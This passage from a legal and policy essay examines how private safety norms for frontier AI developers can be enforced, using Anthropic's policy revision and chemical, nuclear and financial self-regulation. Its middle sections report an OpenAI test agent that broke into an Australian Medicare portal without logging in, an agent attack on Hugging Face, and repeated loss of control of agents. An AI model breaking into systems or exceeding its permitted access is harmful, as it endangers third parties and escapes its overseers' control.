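Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes a senior employee who told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. He concedes that people could easily think the company had bound itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible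 for that".

The two sides disagree less about what Anthropic should do now. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They worry that other developers will copy the retreat without adopting the extra reporting.

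The rule never forced a pause before Anthropic changed it, so a study comparing the company's conduct with the policy in force would have found no violation. But a competitor deciding whether to hold back a model needs to know that Anthropic will still be bound when holding back becomes expensive. Unlike a cotton merchant, who cannot change the rules of the trade on his own, a company that can amend its own promise cannot give that assurance.

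### A pause that nobody had promised

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

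The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that investors will always punish a listed company for waiting.

Developers can therefore be cautious without a pledge, and they can withdraw pledges they have made. But Amodei wants more than voluntary restraint, and in the same essay he called for mandatory independent testing and for regulators with the power to block releases.

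### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI pledges are only three years old, but other industries have much longer records. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes for its members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates its start to 1989. For its first decade, the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

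Supporters of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme expected peer pressure to spread good practice, while sceptics expected companies to join for the reputation and change little. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found that members were improving more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

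Lenox later described three problems that help to explain this. The worst polluters may be the most eager to join because they gain the most from the respectability of membership (adverse selection). Members may make less effort because outsiders cannot tell (moral hazard). Any company can benefit from the industry's good reputation while leaving others to maintain it (free riding). The White House commitments of 2023 were vulnerable to all three because they offered good publicity and nobody checked what the companies did afterward.

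By 2002 the chemical association had tightened its programme, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to its reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to a federal report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the association's programme. Critical ratings of AI companies might have a similar effect, but only if an industry body can change what its members have to do.

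### Why nuclear power and aviation did better

Voluntary schemes have a better record in aviation and nuclear power. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) examined regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories, and found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both industries.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other operators. It rates the plants and shows the ratings to the operators' chief executives, so they know how they compare with their peers. The operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

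INPO is the strongest example of peer pressure, but it has also sometimes needed a public regulator that could close a plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the plant's managers had not fixed the problems.

American aviation encourages pilots to report their own mistakes. Since 1976 pilots have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Anthropic's old policy created the opposite incentive, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's work.

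Unlike the early Responsible Care programme, INPO inspected its members regularly, with consequences for poor results. A common explanation for INPO's success is that one accident could ruin every operator, but chemical companies shared that danger after Bhopal and Responsible Care still disappointed. Shared danger gives an industry a reason to set up a scheme, while each member can still hope that the others will do the work.

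Frontier developers are also partly exposed to one another's accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people asked whether the whole industry was moving too fast, not just OpenAI. But AI developers compete for the same customers, while American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies. A rival's accident might bring a developer new business as well as new regulation, so the developer has less reason to help the rival avoid accidents.

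Competition also makes peer inspection difficult. Nuclear operators could let one another's engineers into their plants without losing business to them. Anthropic is moving research into restricted computing clusters partly to protect its algorithms, and is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers inspect those clusters. Independent evaluators are a more realistic substitute. The permanent access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could come close to INPO's inspections if the evaluators are allowed to compare companies and report poor results to someone who can act on them.

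Joint AI pledges differ most from the nuclear inspection system in the consequences of a bad rating. None of the pledges ties a developer's insurance premiums or permission to operate to an inspector's findings. A nuclear operator with a poor rating could expect to pay more for insurance, and it could not avoid this by lowering the standard, as a developer can with its own safety framework.

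## Who can enforce a private norm against a developer?

A developer's business partners, such as customers, cloud providers and insurers, are best placed to enforce a private norm against it, and they act mainly to protect themselves. Outsiders have to rely on general law, under which a private norm is not binding by itself. However, a court may treat the norm as a promise that misled the public or as evidence of what a careful developer does.

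### The breach of the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia can be used to compare the routes. In an internal OpenAI test on 18 June 2026, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was researching public spending on medicine. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then tried a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without logging in, read parts of internal files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

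OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox where the public reports security flaws. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

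It is hard to name a private norm that OpenAI had clearly broken. Criminal law already forbids breaking into computers, so that rule is not a private norm. A rule requiring developers to tell victims promptly would have been more useful, but developers had not agreed on one. At the White House in 2023, OpenAI promised to share information about risks with governments, but it set no deadline and did not mention victims of particular incidents. The White House Accord and the Paris call came after the breach. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying anyone was at their discretion (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). A custom exists only if people accept the practice as an obligation, so this is strong evidence that there was no custom of prompt notice.

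### Reputation and expulsion

Anyone who deals with a developer can stop doing so if it breaks a norm, without having to prove the violation in court. The developer may then lose sales, staff or its place in an industry body. But people can respond this way only if they know about the violation, and AI developers have no equivalent of the record-keeping judge in the medieval reputation model. Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. If customers punish a company for reporting, other companies will be less willing to report their own violations.

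Rival developers could in theory expel OpenAI from the Frontier Model Forum, but the breach did not harm them and some have had similar trouble. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri claims that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if expelled, OpenAI could still train and sell models.

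Government pressure worked better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, and by 29 September OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). OpenAI needs the Australian government's goodwill on other matters, including copyright in training data. The owner of a small website would have had neither that leverage nor direct access to Altman.

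### Contracts and arbitration

A company can enforce a norm against a developer if the contract between them includes it. The company must prove the term and the breach, and must also prove its own loss to win damages. It may also be able to end the contract.

Cloud providers can make the most serious threat, because a developer cannot train or run large models without computing power. Providers' standard terms commonly forbid customers from breaking into other people's systems, so the agent's conduct might have breached a cloud contract. However, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, so each would damage its own investment by cutting off that developer.

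Business customers and governments can set conditions before they buy. For example, a ministry's contract might require the developer to report any security incident within three days. Services Australia could rely on such a clause only if the government was a customer and the clause also covered incidents outside the service it had bought.

Investors can ask similar questions before they provide money. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, include this kind of due diligence among the ways that markets can govern AI. They express the value of a risky project to an investor as

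RAV = E(X) − λσ(X).

An investor can judge a project by its risk-adjusted value, RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. If E(X) is 100, σ(X) is 40 and λ is 0.5, the project is worth 80. A safeguard that costs 5 and halves the uncertainty raises this to 95 − 10 = 85, so the investor wants it. A safeguard that costs 5 but only protects strangers who cannot sue leaves the uncertainty at 40 and lowers the value to 75. As Tomei and colleagues note, E(X) covers private returns and leaves out harm to others unless somebody deliberately adds it. An investor may therefore insist on good security for model weights, which protects the company's main asset, but not care how soon the company notifies a foreign agency.

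Services Australia had no such contract with OpenAI. An outsider can usually enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give it that right, and companies often exclude this in their standard terms. The portal's terms of use might have created a contract if a court accepted that an AI agent could agree to them on OpenAI's behalf, but Services Australia would still have had to prove a loss.

Arbitration has the same limit, because only parties that have agreed to it can use it. OpenAI had no arbitration agreement with Services Australia and had little reason to make one after the breach.

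### Auditors and certificates

A certifier can withdraw a developer's certificate if the developer fails to meet the written criteria, and the developer then loses any business that depends on it. An auditor can usually only report what it finds. Under the White House Accord, the report goes to a committee of the developer's board, and the accord does not require anyone to inform a victim. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records in August might have urged the company to warn Australia sooner. But with no agreed deadline for a warning, the auditor could not have recorded the delay as a failure to meet a standard.

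A certificate becomes powerful when a company cannot trade without it. Under the plan Demis Hassabis published in July, developers would at first voluntarily give a standards body up to 30 days to test a model before release. Most of the body's board members would be experts from outside the industry. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling the model in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Hassabis modeled the body on FINRA, which already has this kind of control over market access.

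### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is a private body that brokers fund, but much of its power comes from Congress. Federal law prohibits most brokers from trading with the public unless they belong to a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. These brokers cannot escape its rules by resigning unless they also stop trading with the public.

| Power | Where FINRA gets it | The planned AI body |
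|---|---|---|
| Making companies join | Statute | Joining is voluntary |
| Writing rules | Statute, with most rules subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The companies would agree on the rules, with no agency required to approve them |
| Demanding records and testimony | Its own rules, which companies accept by joining | Only what developers agree to |
| Fining, suspending and expelling | Statute and its own rules; an expelled broker loses access to most of the market | Undefined |
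| Making members arbitrate with customers | Its own rules, effective because membership is compulsory | Not among the planned functions |

Compulsory membership matters more than the power to fine. In *Fiero v FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue a broker to collect a fine. Working brokers still pay, because FINRA can keep them out of the business if they don't. The AI body could also adopt a schedule of fines, but a developer that did not want to pay could resign and keep selling its models.

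FINRA also operates under public supervision. A broker can appeal its disciplinary decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may exercise alone. A private AI body with legal power to keep models off the American market would probably face the same objection. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

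Even full FINRA-style powers would not have given Services Australia a remedy, because FINRA's arbitration rules give brokers' customers a right to bring claims, and Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer. Exclusion from the American market would also mean little to a foreign developer that did not sell there. Hassabis wanted his standards to apply to every frontier model but did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

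### Insurance

An insurer can require safeguards before it agrees to cover a developer, and charge more if those safeguards are weak. After a loss, it may refuse to pay if the developer broke a condition of the policy or misdescribed its safeguards. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial building owners who fitted new roofs to get better terms after premiums rose. Cyber insurers charge more, or refuse cover, when a client has poor security.

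A new roof reduces the claims an insurer has to pay. A liability insurer has the same interest in preventing harm to a stranger only if the stranger could make the developer pay for it. Services Australia had no obvious claim, so OpenAI's insurer had little reason to care how long the company took to send the email. If courts start to hold developers liable for such harm, insurers will have a reason to demand better conduct from every client, and victims will have a better chance of being compensated. Insurance can therefore make legal liability more effective, but it does not create it.

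Tomei and colleagues also explain why AI risk is difficult to price. Insurers cannot easily see why a model fails, and many companies build on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses across several industries at once.

### When a broken pledge becomes deception

In the United States, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that misleads the public about its products or practices. They do not have to show that a pledge was binding, only that the company's statement was about something important and was likely to mislead people. A voluntary commitment can therefore have legal consequences for a developer that never meant to accept a legal duty.

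California is testing this in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face in July. He alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also cites the access to Australian government websites and more than 80 occasions when OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during tests. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

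Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two defendants named so far, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to the public. Complying with an order to isolate dangerous tests properly might cost the company more than either amount.

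This route depends on how specific the original statement was. A prosecutor can compare a promise to keep test agents off the internet with what happened, but would struggle to prove that a company lacked "prudence at the frontier". Developers can reduce their legal risk by promising less or using vaguer words, which would also make the private norms less useful to everyone else.

California's second claim avoids this problem because it does not depend on a promise. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the community. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, claiming deceptive practices, nuisance, negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida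 is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

Public officials decide whether to bring these cases, and any penalties go to public funds. Services Australia would not receive a share of any penalties California collected. But if the court ordered OpenAI to test agents more safely, the order would also protect computers in Canberra, even though Australia is not a party to the case.

### Misleading investors

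Securities law protects people who buy or sell a company's shares, including shares in private companies. Under the main American antifraud rule, investors who sue must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to them, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC can bring its own case without proving that any investor lost money.

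If OpenAI had sold shares at the end of August and told the buyers that none of its agents had ever entered an outside system without permission, the buyers might have had a claim once that statement proved false and the shares lost value. Services Australia would not have had this claim, because it had not bought any shares.

Shareholders can also sue directors who make no serious attempt to oversee a risk central to the business. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), in which a Delaware court allowed such a claim to proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker after a deadly outbreak of food poisoning. Any damages in such a suit go to the company, not to the people its products injured.

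### Tugboats without radios

An injured stranger's main way to claim compensation is to sue for negligence. The stranger must show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused damage that the law recognises. Shared practice matters mostly to whether the developer fell below the standard of care. If every competitor runs a certain safety test, the test is evidently feasible, and a developer that skipped it has to explain why.

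A developer that follows the custom of its trade may still lose a negligence suit. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Only one tug company routinely supplied its vessels with radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because an adequate radio cost little and could have saved the barges. He wrote that a trade's customs are persuasive, but that the trade "never may set its own tests". The court was deciding whether the tugs were fit for the voyage, but American courts have since applied its reasoning to negligence generally.

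Hand later put the comparison into algebra in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). He reasoned that a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose it costs $1 million to cut a dangerous test off from the internet, and the test otherwise has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 million of damage. The expected loss is $4 million, so a developer that omits the step is careless even if all its rivals omit it too. Courts seldom have such exact figures, and they disagree about how literally to take the formula.

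American courts have traditionally made an exception for doctors, whose customary practice usually sets the standard. AI developers would benefit from similar treatment, but their practices are newer and less settled. Australian courts also weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations that deploy agents can no longer plead that an agent's conduct was unforeseeable, because published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that runs its own agents, as OpenAI did. Generally, only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened.

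Besides proving carelessness, the hospital in the earlier example, which a criminal attacked with a frontier model, would have to prove that the missing test would have revealed the danger and led the developer to block the attack. The developer would reply that the criminal was responsible. Written norms help the hospital show what careful developers do, which gives developers a reason not to write strict ones.

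Services Australia might have sued in Australia, where the harm occurred, or in California, where OpenAI is based. It could have argued that a careful developer would not give open internet access to an agent that lacked normal safeguards. A claim about the delay in notice would have been harder to make without a custom of prompt notice. The bigger difficulty would have been showing damage that the law compensates. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and that the government decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform. Courts often restrict negligence claims for financial loss, such as the cost of an investigation, when nobody has suffered injury or damage to property.

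### What Australia could obtain

Services Australia could not use contract, arbitration, audit or insurance against OpenAI, because these are for people who already have a relationship with the developer. Reputational pressure helped only because a prime minister was complaining. Outsiders can sue for negligence, but they can be compensated only for damage they can prove. If a public official chooses to sue for deception or nuisance, the suit can protect outsiders without proof of damage.

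Criminal law did not help either. The police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the breach broke no current law, but the Associated Press found it unclear whether the access was illegal. The Associated Press's description is safer because no court has considered the question. A prosecutor would also have had difficulty proving intent, since Australia's basic federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and OpenAI maintains that the incident was unintentional.

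The Australian government is turning to public law. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious misconduct by its AI. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create a regulator that can impose penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty. If another agent entered an Australian portal before the legislation passed, its developer could still decide when to tell the government.

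## What happens when national laws conflict?

Once Australia's planned law takes effect, a developer active in Australia, California, New York and the EU will have to comply with the laws of all four. Shared private norms can make this easier where the laws merely differ, because the developer can follow the strictest rule everywhere, but they cannot help it obey two laws that require opposite things. Mandatory rules limit contracts in a similar way. Direct conflicts seem uncommon so far, since many apparent ones disappear once the developer uses an exception or treats each market separately.

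### Why courts want the law of a country

Suppose the Seoul bank and the Californian developer from the earlier example want to avoid both countries' laws, so they agree that "the accepted safety norms of frontier AI" will govern their contract. If their dispute reached a German court, the judge would apply the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I. Under Article 3, "the law chosen by the parties" governs a contract, and courts generally take this to mean the law of a country. According to Recital 13, parties may still incorporate "a non-State body of law" into their contract by reference. In 2005 the European Commission had proposed letting parties choose internationally recognised principles, such as UNIDROIT's, as the governing law itself, but the final regulation omitted this option.

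The governing law decides whether a contract is valid, how to fill its gaps, and what a party owes for a breach. Rules incorporated into the contract have less force because they are only contract terms, which the governing law can invalidate. The bank and the developer could therefore copy a testing standard into their contract and have a German court enforce it, but some country's law would still govern the contract.

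The English Court of Appeal explained the difference in *Beximco v Shamil Bank* (2004). A Bahraini Islamic bank had financed a group of companies under agreements governed by English law, "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a". When the bank sued for repayment, the borrowers argued that the deals were really loans at interest, which Islamic law forbids. According to the judgment, published by the National Archives, the bank's expert on Islamic law thought that approval by the bank's own religious board settled whether the agreements complied with Islamic law. The borrowers' expert, a former judge in Pakistan, thought a court would have to decide that question.

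The court held that the treaty then in force, the predecessor of Rome I, allowed parties to choose only the law of a country, so it did not have to decide between the experts. This ruled out both Sharia and the *lex mercatoria*. The borrowers argued that they wanted only to incorporate the Islamic rules on interest into an English contract. The court said that parties can incorporate specific "black letter" provisions, such as particular articles of the French Civil Code, but that a general reference to Sharia did not identify any.

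A contract that referred to "prudence at the frontier" would fail in the same way. A clause requiring the developer to follow a named version of its safety framework would be much more likely to succeed, because a judge could read the framework to see what it required.

Courts also have a practical reason to insist on national law. When a contract does not address a question, a judge can look for the answer in a country's statutes and past cases. The safety norms of frontier developers do not cover how long a customer has to sue or how to calculate damages, so a judge who applied only those norms would have to invent the answers.

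### What arbitrators and the Hague Principles allow

Arbitrators have more freedom than courts, because most arbitration laws let parties choose "rules of law", which include rules that no state made. Opalesque describes an English case that contrasts with *Beximco*. The parties had asked an arbitrator to apply Shia Sharia, and the court accepted this because the Arbitration Act 1996 lets a tribunal decide by "other considerations" that the parties agree on. A similar choice can therefore fail in an English court but succeed before an arbitrator in England.

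The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation, offers its *Principles on Choice of Law in International Commercial Contracts* (2015) as a non-binding model for legislatures. Article 3 would bring courts closer to arbitrators by letting parties choose non-state rules even if a court will hear their dispute, unless that court's own law provides otherwise. Few countries have accepted this idea, although Paraguay adopted it by statute in 2015.

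Even under the Hague Principles, today's AI norms would probably not qualify. The rules must be "generally accepted" internationally as a neutral and balanced set. The HCCH commentary excludes one party's standard terms and requires that the rules be able to resolve common contract problems. Their source should represent diverse legal, political and economic perspectives, and rules that favour one side of an industry's transactions would probably fail. The UNIDROIT Principles meet these tests, but a safety code that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for themselves would not, because it would come only from sellers and contain little about contracts. The companies could still write parts of it into their contracts as ordinary terms.

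### The rules that parties cannot avoid

Some national rules apply whatever law the parties choose. Article 9 of Rome I calls them overriding mandatory provisions and limits the term to rules that a country considers crucial to its public interests. They are a narrower group than ordinary mandatory rules, many of which the parties can avoid by choosing another country's law.

For example, the Seoul bank might open a branch in Paris and order a system that reads its employees' emotions from their faces. The EU's AI Act bans most such systems in workplaces. Even if the contract chose Korean law, a French court would probably apply the ban and refuse to order delivery. The rest of the contract could remain in force. The HCCH commentary on the Hague Principles explains that a mandatory rule displaces the chosen law only to the extent that the two are incompatible, so Korean law could still determine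 whether the bank gets its deposit back.

A court can sometimes apply another country's mandatory rules too. Under Article 9(3), a German judge may give effect to a Korean rule that makes performing the contract in Korea unlawful. The judge has to consider the rule's purpose and the consequences of applying or ignoring it. This discretion makes outcomes harder to predict.

Arbitration does not avoid these limits, because a court can refuse to enforce an award under the public-policy exception in Article V(2)(b) of the United Nations' *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (the New York Convention). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Public policy as a bar to enforcement* points out that states approach public policy differently, so a party cannot be sure that an award enforceable in one country will be enforceable in another.

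The leading American case on mandatory law in arbitration is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mitsubishi Motors Corp. v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth, Inc.* (1985). A Japanese car maker wanted arbitrators in Japan to hear its dispute with a dealer in Puerto Rico, who had raised claims under American antitrust law. The court let the arbitrators decide those claims too. But it added that American courts, when asked to enforce the award, could check whether the arbitrators had considered the antitrust claims. It also warned that it would not uphold a contract whose choices of forum and governing law together stripped a party of its rights under the statute.

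The European Court of Justice went further in *Eco Swiss v Benetton* (1999). Arbitrators in the Netherlands had ordered Benetton to pay damages for ending a licence to make watches. Benetton then argued that the licence broke EU competition law, a point that nobody had raised in the arbitration. The court held that the competition rule was a matter of public policy. A national court that annuls awards for violating its own public policy must therefore also annul awards that violate this rule.

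No court has yet decided which duties in the AI Act have this status. The bans are more likely to qualify than the duties to keep documents. If the bans do qualify, a private norm that permitted banned conduct would be worthless in Europe, even if backed by an arbitration clause.

### One clause, two answers

After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, courts in London and New York ruled in opposite ways on the same clause. A Lehman subsidiary had signed contracts, called swaps, to exchange payments with companies that sold notes to investors. A trustee, part of the bank BNY Mellon, held the collateral. Under the clause, Lehman normally had first claim on the collateral if a swap ended early, but the investors came first if Lehman's own default ended it.

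The order of payment could decide who got most of the collateral. Suppose the collateral was worth $100 million, Lehman was owed $80 million and the investors were owed $100 million. If Lehman were paid first, it would receive $80 million, leaving $20 million for the investors. After the flip, the investors would receive the full $100 million and Lehman would receive nothing.

The parties had chosen English law, and the English courts upheld the flip clause. English law forbids arrangements that take property away from a company because it has become insolvent. But the Court of Appeal held in 2009 that Lehman's priority had been conditional from the start, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in 2011 that this was a genuine commercial bargain. In January 2010, Judge James Peck of the bankruptcy court in New York ruled that the clause was unenforceable. American bankruptcy law generally bars terms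 that change a debtor's rights because it has filed for bankruptcy, and he held that paying the investors first would break this rule. He recognised that his ruling conflicted with the Court of Appeal's, and the conflict meant that the trustee could not safely pay either side.

The parties to that case settled before an American appeal court could rule. In 2016 another New York bankruptcy judge upheld similar clauses in a case about 44 other deals, and a federal appeals court affirmed the result in 2020 because the bankruptcy code makes an exception for swaps. The conflict therefore shrank over a decade because judges reinterpreted American law. The shared wording had not prevented the conflict, since the dispute depended on insolvency law, which the parties could not choose. The Hague Principles do not cover insolvency.

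AI developers could face the same problem. They might agree that if one of them goes bankrupt, its model weights will pass to a safe custodian instead of being sold to the highest bidder. An American bankruptcy court might refuse to enforce that term because it would take a valuable asset from creditors as soon as the company failed.

### Four situations a developer can face

A contract cannot change a developer's legal obligations to a regulator, so how much a private norm can achieve depends on how the national laws relate to each other.

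If no law covers the point, the norm can supply the whole rule. Australian law set no deadline for OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, so a three-day industry deadline would not have conflicted with it and would have depended only on developers' willingness to comply.

If national laws set different minimums, developers can adopt a shared norm of meeting the highest one on each point. Companies then don't need to work out a separate procedure for every country. The norm adds no duty in the country with the strictest law, but it extends that law's protection to the other countries.

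Sometimes one country forbids conduct that another permits but does not require. A developer can obey the strict rule everywhere, or only where it applies. The US Supreme Court addressed this situation in *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993), in which London reinsurers argued that British law allowed conduct for which they faced claims under American law. The court found no conflict, because British law did not require the conduct and the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by refraining. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought a court should also ask whether applying American law at all was reasonable, given Britain's own thorough regulation of the industry. A permissive law may reflect a considered policy, and a private norm that extends the strict rule worldwide overrides that policy without that country's consent.

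A shared norm can at best make true conflicts between national laws less frequent and prescribe what developers should do when one arises. For instance, developers could agree to tell both governments at once and to challenge the conflicting order in court before choosing which law to break. That would make their conduct more predictable but not lawful.

### The shortest deadline wins

Different minimum requirements can be compatible, as incident reporting shows. From January 2027, three sets of rules with reporting deadlines will be in force. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which binds only the developers that sign it, sets a deadline for each kind of harm. California allows 15 days for any critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours.

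| Incident | EU code | California | New York | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer loses control of a model, which disables critical infrastructure and injures people | 2 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days |
| Thieves steal model weights, and people are injured as a result | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Developer loses control of a model, and someone dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

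Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has escaped control and shut down a hospital's power supply, injuring patients. The EU report is due on Wednesday, the New York report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and the California report on 16 March. The developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting to every authority by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. If the incident still posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California would also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, which means by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

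The deadlines may run from different moments. The EU period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and California's starts when it discovers the incident. If tᵢ is the moment the clock starts under law i and dᵢ is the time allowed, a report satisfies every law when the developer sends it by

min(t₁ + d₁, t₂ + d₂, …, tₙ + dₙ).

A developer can comply with any number of countries' reporting deadlines by meeting the earliest one, because no legislature punishes a developer for reporting early. This would fail only if some country prohibited the report.

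The requirements for what reports contain can also be combined. The EU code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, so a common procedure could send both to every authority. Where the laws cover different events, a norm could require reports on every event that either law covers, though some of those reports would be unnecessary.

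Californian and EU law also share two gaps, according to the comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite. Neither requires developers to report near misses, and neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. Developers could agree to report both. Most of the value of a private norm on reporting may come from filling these gaps, since the law already covers the worst cases.

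### Are there any true conflicts?

Two national laws do not truly conflict if an exception, a licence or a separate product for each country lets the developer obey both. The developer may also lawfully leave one of the markets, though this may be expensive and does not cancel duties that have already arisen. Several apparent conflicts look different once these options are considered.

Export controls can conflict with a regulator's right to inspect. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. If it had demanded access to one of the Anthropic models that the US Department of Commerce restricted in June 2026, the company might have needed an American licence to comply. Inviting European officials to California might not have helped, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to foreign nationals as an export even inside the United States.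 A licence would remove the conflict, but if the US government refused one and the AI Office still insisted on access, the developer could not obey both. Withdrawing the model from Europe might not end an investigation into what the developer had already done there.

China's Data Security Law can create a similar conflict, because it forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Suppose the EU's AI Office asked DeepSeek for training records stored in Hangzhou. If the AI Office counts as such a body and Beijing withholds approval, DeepSeek would have to break either EU or Chinese law. A private norm on transparency would not help, since neither the EU nor China would accept it as an excuse.

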